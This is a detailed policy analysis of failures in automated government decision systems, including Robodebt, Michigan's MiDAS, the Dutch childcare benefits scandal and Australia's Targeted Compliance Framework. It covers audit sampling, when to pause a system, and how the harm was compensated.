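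Treating everyone alike also kept lower-court judges from acting on their doubts. Some district judges had interpreted the law more leniently, but the higher court overturned their rulings, and most other district judges followed the higher court. A lawyer would therefore have had good reason to advise a parent not to appeal. The Australian department avoided court because a ruling might end its scheme, whereas Dutch officials could cite a ruling in their favour in every case.

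The Venice Commission, consulted by the Dutch parliament, found serious and systemic failings in all branches of government, although it considered the Netherlands a well-functioning state under the rule of law. It urged parliament to examine bills and ministers more closely. It also suggested giving judges a way to alert lawmakers when a statute produces unjust results, and reconsidering Article 120 of the constitution, which forbids judges to decide whether an Act of Parliament is constitutional. The 2024 parliamentary inquiry was harsher. Its report concluded, as the title indicates, that the legislature, the government and the judges had all been blind to people and to the law.

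Article 120 is a weak excuse for what happened, because the court changed course without constitutional review, using ordinary administrative law that had been in force throughout. Dutch judges could also set aside a statute that conflicted with a human rights treaty. The parliamentary criticism is more persuasive on another point: a legislature that includes no exception for hardship invites judges to conclude that it did not want one.

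### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

In January 2016 the US state of Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. Nurses had previously set the hours using their own judgement. The algorithm sorted people into groups by their answers to a questionnaire, and some lost a large part of their care. One woman with cerebral palsy went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

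Legal Aid of Arkansas sued for a small group of clients in January 2017. Within weeks a judge temporarily stopped the state from applying the algorithm to them, and in May 2018 he barred its use for everyone. The temporary order came quickly because the harm was physical and continuing. Someone left alone without help to eat or use the toilet cannot wait for a trial, whereas a court can usually order a refund later if an agency wrongly collects a debt.

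The legal ground was also narrow. Arkansas had not given the public proper notice before adopting the new method, so the judge did not have to decide whether the algorithm was any good. This defect made the rule invalid for every recipient. The case exposed faults in the program, including one that miscalculated the care of people with cerebral palsy, but the claimants could have won without finding them. But an agency that loses on these grounds can give proper notice and adopt a similar rule.

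The Idaho case took longer because the court had to examine the formula itself. People with developmental disabilities sued in January 2012 after the state cut their care budgets. The state called its budget formula a trade secret and refused to reveal it until a judge ordered it to. The claimants' experts then found that officials had thrown out about two-thirds of the records collected to build the formula, because the data were unreliable. Early orders protected the people who had sued, but the judge did not rule that the method violated due process until March 2016.

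### The wait before the lawsuit

| Litigation | First harm to filing | Filing to effect | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas home care | About 12 months | Weeks for the claimants, 16 months for everyone | Ban on the algorithm |
| Michigan federal case | 18 months | 4 months to the end of automatic findings, about 21 to the settlement | Review of past findings |
| *Bauserman* | 23 months | 100 months | Approved compensation |
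| Masterton and Amato | 46 months | 9 months | End of averaging |
| *Bates* | More than 16 years | 44 months | Ruling that Horizon was unreliable |
| Dutch benefit appeals | Varied by parent | Most of a decade | Reversal of the all-or-nothing rule |

In the Robodebt and Horizon cases, the wait for a lawsuit lasted much longer than the lawsuit itself. Judges cannot start cases, and the people harmed needed a funder before they could sue. In Arkansas, legal aid lawyers knew their clients and could see that many had lost care at once. The Horizon postmasters had to find one another, find lawyers, and then persuade an investor that the case would make a profit.

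Money alone would not have been enough. Masterton had lawyers, but her case nearly ended up with no live dispute for the court to decide. Castleton might have lost even with a lawyer if nobody had disclosed the error log. The Dutch parents had live disputes before a court with all the power it needed, but the judges did not question the tax authority's reading of the law until 2019. No single reform would have fixed all of these cases. Public money for test cases would have helped most in Australia, and earlier disclosure would have helped most in Britain.

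If Victoria Legal Aid had been able to file its first case in July 2017, when Hanks gave his talk, and the government had resisted for the same nine months, averaging would have ended in April 2018 instead of November 2019. At the scheme's average rate, that could have spared about 150,000 people.

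## Audits and ombudsman investigations

Complaints, appeals and lawsuits start with someone who suspects a decision is wrong and has the energy to say so. An auditor can instead pick decisions at random from a list, and so can catch errors that nobody has noticed. Many ombudsmen can also open investigations on their own initiative, although most of their work begins with complaints.

### What a small random sample can show

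If 5% of an agency's decisions are wrong, an auditor who checks 59 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Each decision has a 95% chance of being correct, so the chance that all 59 are correct is 0.95^59, or a little under 5%. The result is about the same whether the agency made ten thousand decisions or a million.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the error rate when an auditor finds no errors. If 1% of decisions were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time. An auditor who finds none in 300 can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases sampled, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error. Even a 1% error rate can harm many people. At that rate, nearly 8,000 of Robodebt's 794,000 debts would have been false.

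Sampling can find errors much faster than waiting for complaints. If only one victim in 2,000 complained, the imaginary agency that got 200 of its 10,000 weekly decisions wrong would have waited about 345 years for its complaint alarm. An auditor who checked 149 random decisions from a single week would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. At two hours a case, the audit would take about 300 hours. One wrong decision may be a clerk's slip, but the auditor can find the cause and then look for other errors it produced.

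A simple random sample can miss a fault that affects only a small group. Suppose that 2% of claimants move on and off benefit during the year, and that the program gets half of their decisions wrong. Only 1% of all decisions are then wrong, and a random sample of 59 cases has a 45% chance of including an error. Five cases drawn at random from the small group have a 97% chance. It makes sense to sample separately from groups that a program might treat badly and from the decisions that can do the most damage.

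### Records, law and independence

These calculations hold only if the auditor can recognise a wrong decision. If her checks catch only half of the errors, she needs 119 cases instead of 59 for the same chance of finding one. If her checks cannot catch the error at all, examining more cases will not help.

An auditor needs the original records, because the agency's own file may repeat the mistake. An auditor who compared a Robodebt notice with the annual income on file would have found that the department had calculated correctly. Only payslips or bank statements could show what the person had earned in each fortnight. In Michigan, Government Technology reported that judges' rulings and internal records pointed to trouble importing data into MiDAS from a 30-year-old mainframe. Officials would neither confirm nor deny this. Anyone who checked MiDAS's findings only against its own data would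 have missed such a problem.

An auditor or ombudsman needs to test decisions against the law, which ordinary software testing does not do. She also has to be independent enough to choose the cases herself, obtain documents the agency would rather withhold, and publish conclusions it dislikes.

### What Michigan's auditor found

The Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *Archive 2016* lists an audit of MiDAS in February of that year and another of the unemployment agency's services to claimants in April. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), the February audit found that judges had affirmed the agency's position in only 8% of fraud cases, compared with 21% of other cases. The backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. The agency said that it generally agreed with the auditor and that nobody had breached its servers.

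The April audit looked more closely at how the agency treated the people it accused. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the auditor wanted the agency to explain its accusations better and gather more information before finding fraud.

These criticisms were right, but the agency had ended its fully automatic findings six months before the first audit came out. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, from a later lawsuit, describes how the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, had the automatic findings turned off around August 2015 after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. In September an official at the US Department of Labor, which was reviewing the agency's practices, told her that an automated system may not make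 fraud findings and that the agency had to investigate fully and let the person respond first. Moffet-Massey replied that her staff had spent countless hours on the rules and found no such limit. In November the department formally concluded that the practice had broken federal regulations.

The federal officials had applied a legal test that the agency had not applied itself. Stephen Geskey, the lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had not reviewed whether it was lawful to spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks. He also said that he had advised against the program's rules for finding fraud and that nobody had followed his advice. The judge could not tell from the evidence whether he had given this advice to Moffet-Massey, her predecessor or both.

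Earlier audits may have made matters worse. Carr recounts that, before MiDAS, the state auditor found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. The Associated Press (2017) counted at least five critical audits between 2011 and January 2017. In the latest, auditors faulted the agency for not being aggressive enough in pursuing employers who owed it money. If auditors mostly criticise an agency for failing to collect money, its managers have a reason to buy a system that collects more. Auditors could counter this by sampling the people an agency has accused as well as those it has paid, and reporting the mistakes in both groups.

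Michigan's auditor general works for the legislature, so it is independent of the unemployment agency. But the legislature also benefited from the penalties. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the fund for penalties and interest had reached about $155 million by December 2016, and that lawmakers had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the budget.

### Where the 93% came from

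The best-known figure about MiDAS, a 93% reversal rate for fraud findings, came from the agency's own review. In 2016, after Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, had asked for an inquiry, staff re-examined 22,427 of about 53,600 findings. They overturned 20,965 and upheld 1,462, according to the Associated Press (2017). The computer had made all the findings in this first batch by itself.

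Levin then called for a review of the rest, and the overall reversal rate fell. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives final results for 62,784 findings that people had not appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that it had referred to an investigator. In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. If the 40,195 included the first batch, the agency reversed only about 74% of the other automatic findings, so the first batch was not typical.

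People still use the 93% figure, however. Kohl applies it to more than 60,000 findings, which would mean about 56,000 were false instead of 44,000. The usual figure of 40,000 people wrongly accused is also doubtful. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives about 40,000 as the number of people whose cases the agency was reviewing, including those it had accused correctly. Three months later the agency put that number at 49,910. If the 70% applied equally to all of them, the agency had wrongly accused about 35,000 people.

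The auditor's finding that judges affirmed 8% of appealed cases added to the confusion, because the remaining 92% is close to the 93% figure. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reported the remainder as a "92% error rate". But it includes cases that judges dismissed, modified or sent back to the agency, as well as those they reversed.

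| Share | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | Fraud appeals in the February 2016 audit | Judges did not affirm the agency's finding |
| 93% | First 22,427 automatic findings under review | The agency reversed its own finding |
| 85% | 40,195 automatic findings without an appeal | The agency reversed its own finding |
| 44% | 22,589 findings referred to an investigator, without an appeal | The agency reversed its own finding |
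| 41% | Appeals of all kinds, year to September 2016 | Judges reversed or modified the decision |

The agency's accusations rarely survived a hearing, but the share of appeals it lost, like any overturn rate, does not measure how many accusations were false. The agency's review is a much better guide because it covered everyone who had not appealed, and only 4,955 cases had been through appeals. The agency also had good reason to keep reversals down, which makes such a high figure more believable.

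A reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing. The agency said that in most of these cases people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The agency has an interest in making its mistakes look smaller, but overpayment is different from fraud, and the 85% is only the share of automatic fraud accusations that the agency could not defend.

The review also suggests that adding an official may not be enough to make an automated decision safe. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the fraud findings that involved staff and reversed 47.5% of them. In 72% of these reversals, the finding had come from averaging wages over a quarter, which the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. An official who relied on the same averaged wages could easily reach the same false conclusion. Findings that involved an official were wrong less often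 than fully automated ones, though the computer may have sent different kinds of cases to staff.

### The 2017 inquiry into Robodebt

Glenn's investigation as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, published in April 2017, was the best early chance for an independent body to stop Robodebt. It concentrated on how Human Services had introduced the online system, including whether people could understand the letters, use the website and get help. His recommendations dealt with serious problems in these areas, but the report did not settle whether the law allowed income averaging.

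The investigators asked whether Human Services had modelled how many debts were likely to be too high. The department said it had not, although its officials had calculated in 2014 how much averaging added to the debts. Staff could have taken a random sample of 59 debts, obtained payslips from the employers, and recalculated each one. This would have been much less work than the hundreds of thousands of reviews the department was planning.

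The report accepted that the debts were accurate on the information the department had at the time. This is true of almost any debt based on averaging income, because an average can be correct even if the person never earned that amount in any fortnight.

Human Services influenced the wording of the report. Investigators commonly show an agency a draft so that it can correct factual mistakes, but the Royal Commission heard that officials had proposed extensive changes and that one of them saw this as a chance to co-write the report. Ministers then cited the passage about accuracy to defend the scheme against critics, even though the inquiry had avoided the question of whether the scheme was legal.

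In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson of Social Services, who had objected to averaging in 2015, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. It called this serious corrupt conduct but did not refer her to prosecutors, because it had too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions from the Commission's own investigation cannot be used in a criminal trial. It made no new recommendations because the government had already carried out the Royal Commission's proposals for improving how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

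Wilson's deception made the investigators' job harder, but they could have read the legislation without her help. Hanks, a barrister, publicly called averaging unlawful three months after the report. If the office had commissioned an opinion from a barrister like him, it might have reached the same conclusion before publishing.

### A clearer report in the Netherlands

In August 2017 the Dutch national ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, criticised the tax authority's treatment of more than 200 parents who had used the same childminding agency. The authority had stopped their benefits and then kept them waiting for decisions on their objections. He urged the authority to compensate them.

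The authority did not do so at the time, and an official committee proposed compensation for this group of parents only in November 2019. Van Zutphen's investigation was better than Glenn's but made surprisingly little difference to how soon the practice ended. The all-or-nothing repayment rule lasted 26 months after his report, compared with 31 months for averaging in Australia after Glenn's.

An ombudsman can usually only make recommendations, so the authority could accept the criticism without paying anyone. The report also covered only one group investigation, while the repayment rule affected parents across the country. The report did have a slower effect by giving journalists and members of parliament an official account to use in their questions.

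### A new law and an old program

Australia has penalised unemployed people under the Targeted Compliance Framework since July 2018. People who receive benefits must apply for jobs, attend appointments and carry out other tasks. Outside employment contractors set most of these tasks. Anyone who misses one without a valid reason gets a demerit. Someone with five demerits enters the "penalty zone", unless one of two earlier assessments finds that she could not cope with her tasks. The first failure in the penalty zone costs her one week's benefit, and the second costs two weeks'. After the third, the government cancels her payment, and she loses four weeks' money and has to reapply.

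The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains how the cancellations became unlawful. At first, the law said the government "must" reduce or cancel the payment if the person had no reasonable excuse. An official at Services Australia considered the excuse. If the official rejected it and recorded the failure, the computer cancelled the payment.

On 8 April 2022 an amendment changed "must" to "may". After that, an official who had rejected a person's excuse also had to decide whether cancelling the payment was the right response. Someone who missed a morning appointment but came in that afternoon, for example, might not deserve to lose a month's income. But nobody changed the software or the instructions to staff. The computer kept cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded the failure, and officials did not consider whether cancellation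 was right.

The government made 985 of these unlawful decisions before it paused them on 4 July 2024, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). They affected 964 people. (The figure of 9,642 in some reports comes from misreading a footnote mark after the number as a digit.) First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but, on average, 16% of the people using the government's employment service. Almost a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or difficulty with reading.

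The mistake began while officials were preparing the amendment. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which was responsible for the policy, regarded the new wording as a better description of what staff already did. Its policy team assumed its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the amendment meant. The lawyers later said they had never designed the amendment to support automated decisions.

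Services Australia nearly caught the problem. In April 2021 it asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet with the employment department. They met four days later. The department then wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, and that the department understood there would be no impact on Services Australia. The Ombudsman saw no evidence that Services Australia raised the matter again, and the agency could not produce a record of how it had worked out what the change would mean.

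### Quality checks that could not find the error

Both agencies had quality checks, but none of them compared what the computer did with what the amended law required. The employment department tested each software release against its business rules, and the program followed them, but nobody had updated the rules. Services Australia checked whether the law supported its decisions, but its staff believed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so they had no reason to mark cancellations as errors. A separate team looked for signs of poor administration in cases where customers had suffered serious harm, but an automatic cancellation would have seemed normal.

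All 985 decisions were unlawful, so a checker who read the new law would have needed only one case to find the error, while one who used the old business rules could have reviewed all 985 without finding it. The employment service had a caseload of about 700,000 people, and a random sample of 300 would probably not have included anyone who had lost a payment in this way. To find these cases, the checker would have had to start from a list of cancellations.

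The department's routine checks were better at finding technical faults. Two programming errors had kept some people in the penalty zone for too long, and the department's corrections in August and September 2023 created a third. The department found the new error through regular checks by February 2024, after it had affected 73 people, and fixed it in April. But repairs were not always quick. IT staff had identified the first of the original errors in April 2020, more than three years before it was corrected. Together, the two original errors affected 1,165 people.

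### Ten months between discovery and pause

The legal error came to light by accident in September 2023, when outside lawyers advising the employment department on a different matter pointed out that the cancellations might be unlawful. The warning lag was therefore about 17 months, and the stopping lag was about 10 months.

The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for legal advice. It received a draft in March 2024 but did not pause the cancellations until July. The final advice arrived in September. The Ombudsman was not sure that the department should have stopped as soon as it heard of a possible problem, but thought the draft gave it enough reason to act. By waiting, the department left people on very low incomes to bear the risk that the lawyers were right.

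Money does not explain this delay well. The agencies were cancelling about 36 payments a month, and each cancellation saved around 1,500 dollars in benefit. Paying everybody until the lawyers finished would have cost roughly 55,000 dollars a month, which is trivial for a national government. Unlike stopping Robodebt, pausing these cancellations would have left almost all of the wider scheme in place. The department still took ten months. People who depended on the payment could not put pressure on the department by going elsewhere, and most had no way of knowing the law had changed.

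Two months before the lawyers' warning, the Royal Commission had recommended a three-month limit for finalising draft legal advice. The employment department took about six months, but it acted before the advice was final, unlike Social Services with the Clayton Utz draft.

The department made no public announcement when it paused the cancellations, and it did not brief the Ombudsman until 27 November 2024, almost five months later. After the decision to pause, the computer also cancelled the payments of another 45 people under a related rule for people who fail to get back in touch. The Ombudsman's investigation could explain what had gone wrong and press for changes, but it began too late to find the error or stop it. The employment department accepted all seven of the Ombudsman's recommendations. The first was that the department not resume these cancellations until it had systems to keep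 them lawful.

### A safeguard that existed only in the statute

Parliament had tried to prevent such problems. The 2022 law that changed "must" to "may" also required the head of the employment department to establish a Digital Protections Framework, a binding set of rules for the government's employment services covering fair procedure, human rights, transparency, bias, privacy and accessibility.

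The department worked on a draft of the framework during 2022 and 2023. After the Robodebt Royal Commission reported, the department put the draft aside to wait for the government to decide on common rules for automated decisions across all departments. This delayed protection for another group of people on benefits. In August 2025, more than three years after the law took effect, the framework still did not exist. The Ombudsman pointed out that the department could have issued the framework and revised it later if it conflicted with the common rules. Parliament had not set a deadline, which made it easier to keep waiting.

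The framework might not have prevented the unlawful cancellations. The department said the draft largely put existing protections into law, and those protections had failed. But the draft also required automated decisions to be reasonably transparent to the people they affected. If letters had explained that an official was supposed to consider whether cancellation was appropriate, a claimant or her adviser might have asked who had done so.

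### What the second investigation found

The Ombudsman's December 2025 report examined how the department was compensating people and the earlier decisions that had put them at risk of cancellation. It found the compensation approach neither fair nor reasonable, partly because people had to track down old information to support further claims for an error the government had made.

It also found that officials often overturned the contractors' decisions and that the department oversaw the contractors poorly. The department sometimes rated contractors "moderate" on points for which it did not have enough data. The Ombudsman recommended marking such points "not assessed". A moderate score suggests that somebody has checked and found nothing very wrong. Services Australia's penalty letters also gave people too little explanation to judge whether they had grounds to object.

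The problem may affect far more than these 964 people. The Ombudsman noted concerns about cancellations under the rule for people who fail to get back in touch, and cited an analysis in The Guardian that put the number of people who had lost payments illegally at more than 300,000. The Ombudsman did not test that figure because the investigation focused on cancellations for repeated failures in the penalty zone.

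## Stopping a system and repairing its decisions

An agency that receives a credible warning has to decide whether to keep its program running while lawyers and engineers investigate. If the warning is right, the agency also has to correct its past decisions, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them.

### Who can suspend a system

The head of the agency can usually stop a system fastest. The secretary of Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) paused the unlawful benefit cancellations in July 2024 without waiting for a court or a new law. Ministers can also stop a system, and courts can if somebody sues. An ombudsman can normally only recommend stopping it.

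Sometimes the staff closest to a decision have no power to change it. In November 2025 Australia made a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool compulsory in aged care. Assessors recorded a person's condition, and the program decided how much support the government would fund. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the program put many people whose health had worsened on lower levels of support, and that assessors could not override it. People had made 834 requests for internal review by the time the Senate passed a bill to give assessors the final say. The government later offered a narrower change, which, according to independent MP Kate Chaney, covered only results that were "clearly incorrect".

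An override is a much smaller step than a suspension, because an official can correct one person's result while the program continues for everyone else. Overrides work well for occasional mistakes. But if the rule itself is unlawful, officials would first have to recognize that, then override every decision.

Relying on the head of an agency to stop a system is also a problem, since she may have promised the savings it is supposed to produce. One alternative is to let the agency's chief lawyer or internal auditor impose a short pause, perhaps 30 days, which the head could lift early only by giving written reasons. She would still be in charge, but she could no longer keep the system running by leaving a draft unanswered.

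### How much doubt is enough

Suppose an agency demands 10 million dollars a month in overpaid benefits, and a lawyer warns that its method may be invalid. A six-month pause would delay 60 million dollars of demands. Assume that the agency would then never collect 5% of the genuine debts, because people die, move away or go bankrupt. If it carries on instead, it takes money from people who owe nothing. Assume that each dollar wrongly taken causes 50 cents' worth of hardship and paperwork, even if the agency refunds it later.

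Let *f* be the share of the money demanded that the agency expects to be false. For each dollar demanded, continuing costs 0.5*f* and pausing costs 0.05(1 − *f*). These costs are equal when *f* is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%.

The agency can have good reason to pause long before it is sure the method is wrong. If its lawyers see a 50% chance that the method is wrong, and 20% of the money would be wrongly taken in that case, the expected share wrongly taken is 10%. Carrying on for six months would cost 3 million dollars, and pausing would cost 2.7 million. This result depends heavily on the assumption that each wrongly taken dollar costs 50 cents, which is a judgement about hardship. If it cost only 5 cents, the agency would need to expect half the money to be wrongly taken before a pause was justified.

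Pausing is much more harmful when the program also pays people. If a program approved 10,000 claims a week and staff could handle only 2,000 by hand, a four-week shutdown would leave 32,000 people waiting for money. If the program handled 12,000 claims a week after restarting, while 10,000 new ones kept arriving, clearing the backlog would take another 16 weeks.

Stopping only the step that hurts people makes more sense than stopping the whole system. The program can keep approving claims while staff hold its rejections, cuts and demands for repayment until someone has checked them. Some people who are no longer eligible will keep receiving benefits in the meantime, and if the agency intends to reclaim that money, a long pause will leave them with a larger debt.

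### A pause that outlasted the error

DEWR widened its pause in March 2025 to cover more parts of the penalty system for job seekers. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the department promised not to resume payment reductions and cancellations until it could clearly demonstrate that its process was lawful. This reversed the burden of proof, because cancellations had previously continued until somebody raised enough doubt about them.

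Restarting has been slow. Simon Duggan, the department's secretary, wrote in August 2026 that he would let the paused rules resume only once he was satisfied that the decision-making and the software would work within the law (Duggan, in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*). DEWR restarted two of them on 26 October, so it can again cancel the payments of people who do not get back in touch within four weeks and suspend the payments of people who refuse a suitable job. The first cancellations it paused were for repeated failures, and it expects to resume them in early 2027. That pause will then have lasted at least 30 months, longer than the 27 months of unlawful cancellations.

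Duggan told a Senate committee that the time taken was due to the "greater complexity" of making these decisions lawful, according to the Shepparton News. The department is bringing in people to consider each job seeker's circumstances, including the risk of homelessness and any family violence. The Point (2026) reports that the government set aside 44 million dollars to repair the system, mostly to fund these decision-makers, and to pay some compensation.

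By comparison, the pause on cancellations for repeated failures has probably been cheap. Those cancellations had saved roughly 55,000 dollars a month, so 30 months without them would cost about 1.6 million dollars. The 44 million also covers other kinds of decision, and some people may look for work less actively when they face no penalty. Even so, the main expense was building a process that the law had required since 2022.

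### Cancelling every debt

Australia treated everyone alike, cancelling every Robodebt debt that relied even partly on income averaging. The government already knew how much it had taken from each person, so nobody had to find old payslips to get a refund. The blanket cancellation also let some people who really had been overpaid keep the money.

Sorting the genuine debts from the false ones would have taken far longer. Reassessing about 433,000 people at two hours each would have taken about 866,000 hours, or a year's work for about 540 full-time staff. It would also have repeated the original injustice, because people would again have had to prove what they had earned years before.

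The refunds did not pay for the harm the debts had caused, which the government's records could not show. The class action compensated people for that harm later, and much less precisely. The first settlement of 112 million dollars comes to about 260 dollars each if spread evenly over the same 433,000 people. The 2026 settlement adds at most another 1,270 dollars each, before any costs are deducted.

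### The Dutch payments

The Dutch government chose a flat payment of at least 30,000 euros for each parent it recognised as a victim. It had expected several thousand victims but compensated 44,000 people. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, June 2026) summarised an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that at least 20,000 of those people had not been victims. If that is right, the mistaken payments came to at least 600 million euros.

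The dispute is about whether parents received a "stop letter", which gave them a chance to respond before the tax authority stopped their benefit. The government had decided that stopping the benefit without first sending this letter was biased treatment. Many parents said they had received no letter, and the government chose to believe them. But officials warned from the beginning that, according to the authority's records, many of these parents had received one. According to NRC's sources, the junior ministers responsible for the recovery operation did not allow the officials running it to use the records. The government's audit service concluded in 2026 that the records were accurate.

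The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the findings. It replied that nobody could say how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file, and that people widely assumed at the start that the letter records were incomplete. NRC's figure is an estimate based on seven people close to the operation and on internal emails and memos, not on such a reassessment.

The authority had refused for years to believe the parents, so believing them was a reasonable response. That became much harder to defend once officials had records they could check without asking the parents for anything. Checking the records would have slowed some payments, but the parents would not have had to prove their case again. According to NRC's sources, ministers and senior officials feared being accused of mistreating citizens a second time. This fear seems to have had much the same effect as the fear of looking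 soft on fraud, which had made officials reluctant to correct errors in the original scandal.

### Horizon's fixed sums

Britain offers many postmasters a choice between a fixed sum and an individual assessment of their losses. The Horizon Shortfall Scheme, the largest, covers people whom the Post Office wrongly held liable for shortfalls but who were not convicted and did not take part in the group lawsuit. The Post Office expected a few hundred applications when it opened the scheme in 2020. By July 2026 it had received 14,609, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026*.

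The scheme at first assessed every claim individually. Asian Trader reports that 2,049 claims, around a fifth of those paid, took more than a year. The longest took 1,395 working days, or about five and a half years, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Government compensation schemes* (2026). In 2024 the government introduced a fixed offer of £75,000, which more than 9,300 people have since accepted.

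The National Audit Office's *Government's compensation and financial recognition schemes* (2026) measured the difference in speed on a separate scheme for members of the group lawsuit. The figures are averages in working days.

| Stage | Fixed sum | Full assessment |
|---|---|---|
| From a complete claim to final payment | 24 | 147 |
| From registration to final payment | 224 | 521 |

The gap exists partly because people with complicated losses tend to choose assessment. But even people who took the fixed sum waited most of a year after registering.

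Offering a fixed sum is faster than assessing every claim, but it can cost more. Suppose that 500 postmasters each lost 20,000 pounds and another 500 each lost 130,000. Compensating all of them exactly would cost 75 million pounds and require 1,000 assessments. If the government offers everyone a choice between 75,000 pounds and an assessment, those with small losses take the fixed sum and the others ask for an assessment. The total rises to 102.5 million pounds, so the government pays an extra 55,000 pounds for each of the 500 assessments it avoids. That is probably more than an assessment would cost, so the justification has to be that claimants are paid sooner, which matters because some of the actual postmasters died before they received any compensation.

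The business department acknowledges that fixed sums increase the risk of overpayment, underpayment and fraud. Underpayment is the easiest to miss, because nobody examines the losses of anyone who accepts the fixed £75,000. Law Gazette reports that anyone who rejected the fixed offer could not return to it, and that the government would not pay for legal advice on the choice.

A postmaster might have to choose between a fixed 75,000 pounds and an assessment that is equally likely to bring 50,000 or 150,000. The assessment would bring 100,000 on average, but she will take the fixed sum if she cannot risk getting less. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, called this the "fear factor". The inquiry's *Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation* (2025) describes his remedy, which would let people see their first assessed offer and then have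 up to three months to take the fixed sum instead. The postmaster's average would rise to 112,500 pounds, because she could still take 75,000 if she was offered 50,000. But almost everyone would then have a reason to ask for an assessment first, which would lengthen the queue that the fixed sum was meant to shorten.

Williams also found that the Post Office and its advisers were too often needlessly adversarial in their first offers on large claims, which lowered the eventual settlements. Second offers were sometimes at least £100,000 higher. In October 2025 the government agreed to fund legal support for people choosing between the two routes, and to let them ask an independent person for permission to appeal against a fixed sum (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

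People whose convictions Parliament quashed can take a fixed sum of 600,000 pounds. According to a minister's letter summarised by Beyond the Vote (2026), the scheme had made 493 fixed-sum settlements by May 2026. Two months later it had settled 505 claims in total, so nearly everyone who settled chose the fixed sum. A higher flat payment evidently means fewer people need an assessment.

The Post Office ran the shortfall scheme, so postmasters had to ask the organisation that had accused them to decide what it owed them. The inquiry, the National Audit Office and the Public Accounts Committee have called for a standing public body to handle compensation. The government had planned a full statement on the idea by summer 2026, but the committee reported in September that no statement had appeared. In the committee's survey of claimants across all government schemes, 76% said claiming had been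 distressing or retraumatising. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, but the committee's other evidence also suggests that claiming was distressing.

### Compensation for cancelled job seeker payments

DEWR is trying an approach between a flat payment and a full investigation. In October 2026 it began inviting people to claim compensation if its records suggest that it wrongly cancelled their benefit. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* says that a written statement is usually enough to claim the benefit a person would have received. A statement is also usually enough for other losses of up to 250 dollars in total, such as a late fee on a power bill. Claims for larger losses need documents such as medical reports or rent records.

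This is a sensible way to ration checking, since the department spends its time where a mistake would cost most. But the people with the largest losses face the heaviest burden, and someone who lost her home may well have lost her papers too. The scheme compensates distress or humiliation only if they are connected with a physical or psychiatric injury.

The invitations cover job refusals and lost jobs from April 2022, and cancellations from December 2020 in which a software fault generally cut people off too early. An invitation does not guarantee payment, because the department will consider, for example, whether the person had found work by then or was receiving another benefit. It aims to decide within 90 days, but even if it does, someone whose payment it wrongly stopped in December 2020 will have waited about six years.

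The department could have calculated the missing benefit from government records and paid it without requiring an application, at least where the records were clear. Some payments would have gone to people who had started a job and did not need the benefit. Asking everyone to apply avoids that, but it excludes people who have moved, do not read the email or no longer trust the department.

### What current laws require

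From 10 December 2026, Australian government agencies and larger companies that use personal information in significant automated decisions will have to list the kinds of information and decisions in their privacy policies. The new federal rule covers ordinary software as well as AI, and may apply even when a person makes the final decision, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*.

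The APP 1 transparency obligation would have covered Robodebt, but probably without exposing it. The agency could have truthfully stated in its privacy policy that it used tax records to calculate debts, and not mentioned averaging. OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), a paper by Australia's information regulator, notes that the obligation gives people no right to contest a decision and does not require anyone to notify them. Since 1 July 2026, however, a Western Australian law has required public bodies to notify people, explain the automation on request and let them ask for human intervention.

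Even basic disclosure would be an improvement. In October 2025 the OAIC checked the websites of 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, and only four disclosed that they did so.

In July 2026 the Australian government assigned the Attorney-General to develop a common framework for automated decision-making in federal agencies. The Royal Commission had recommended one three years earlier, and *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024), from the Attorney-General's Department, had already drawn more than 40 submissions on what the framework should contain. Meanwhile, iTnews reports that a government bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations", including the exercise of discretion, in the National Disability Insurance Scheme. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned that such decisions would be harder to challenge.

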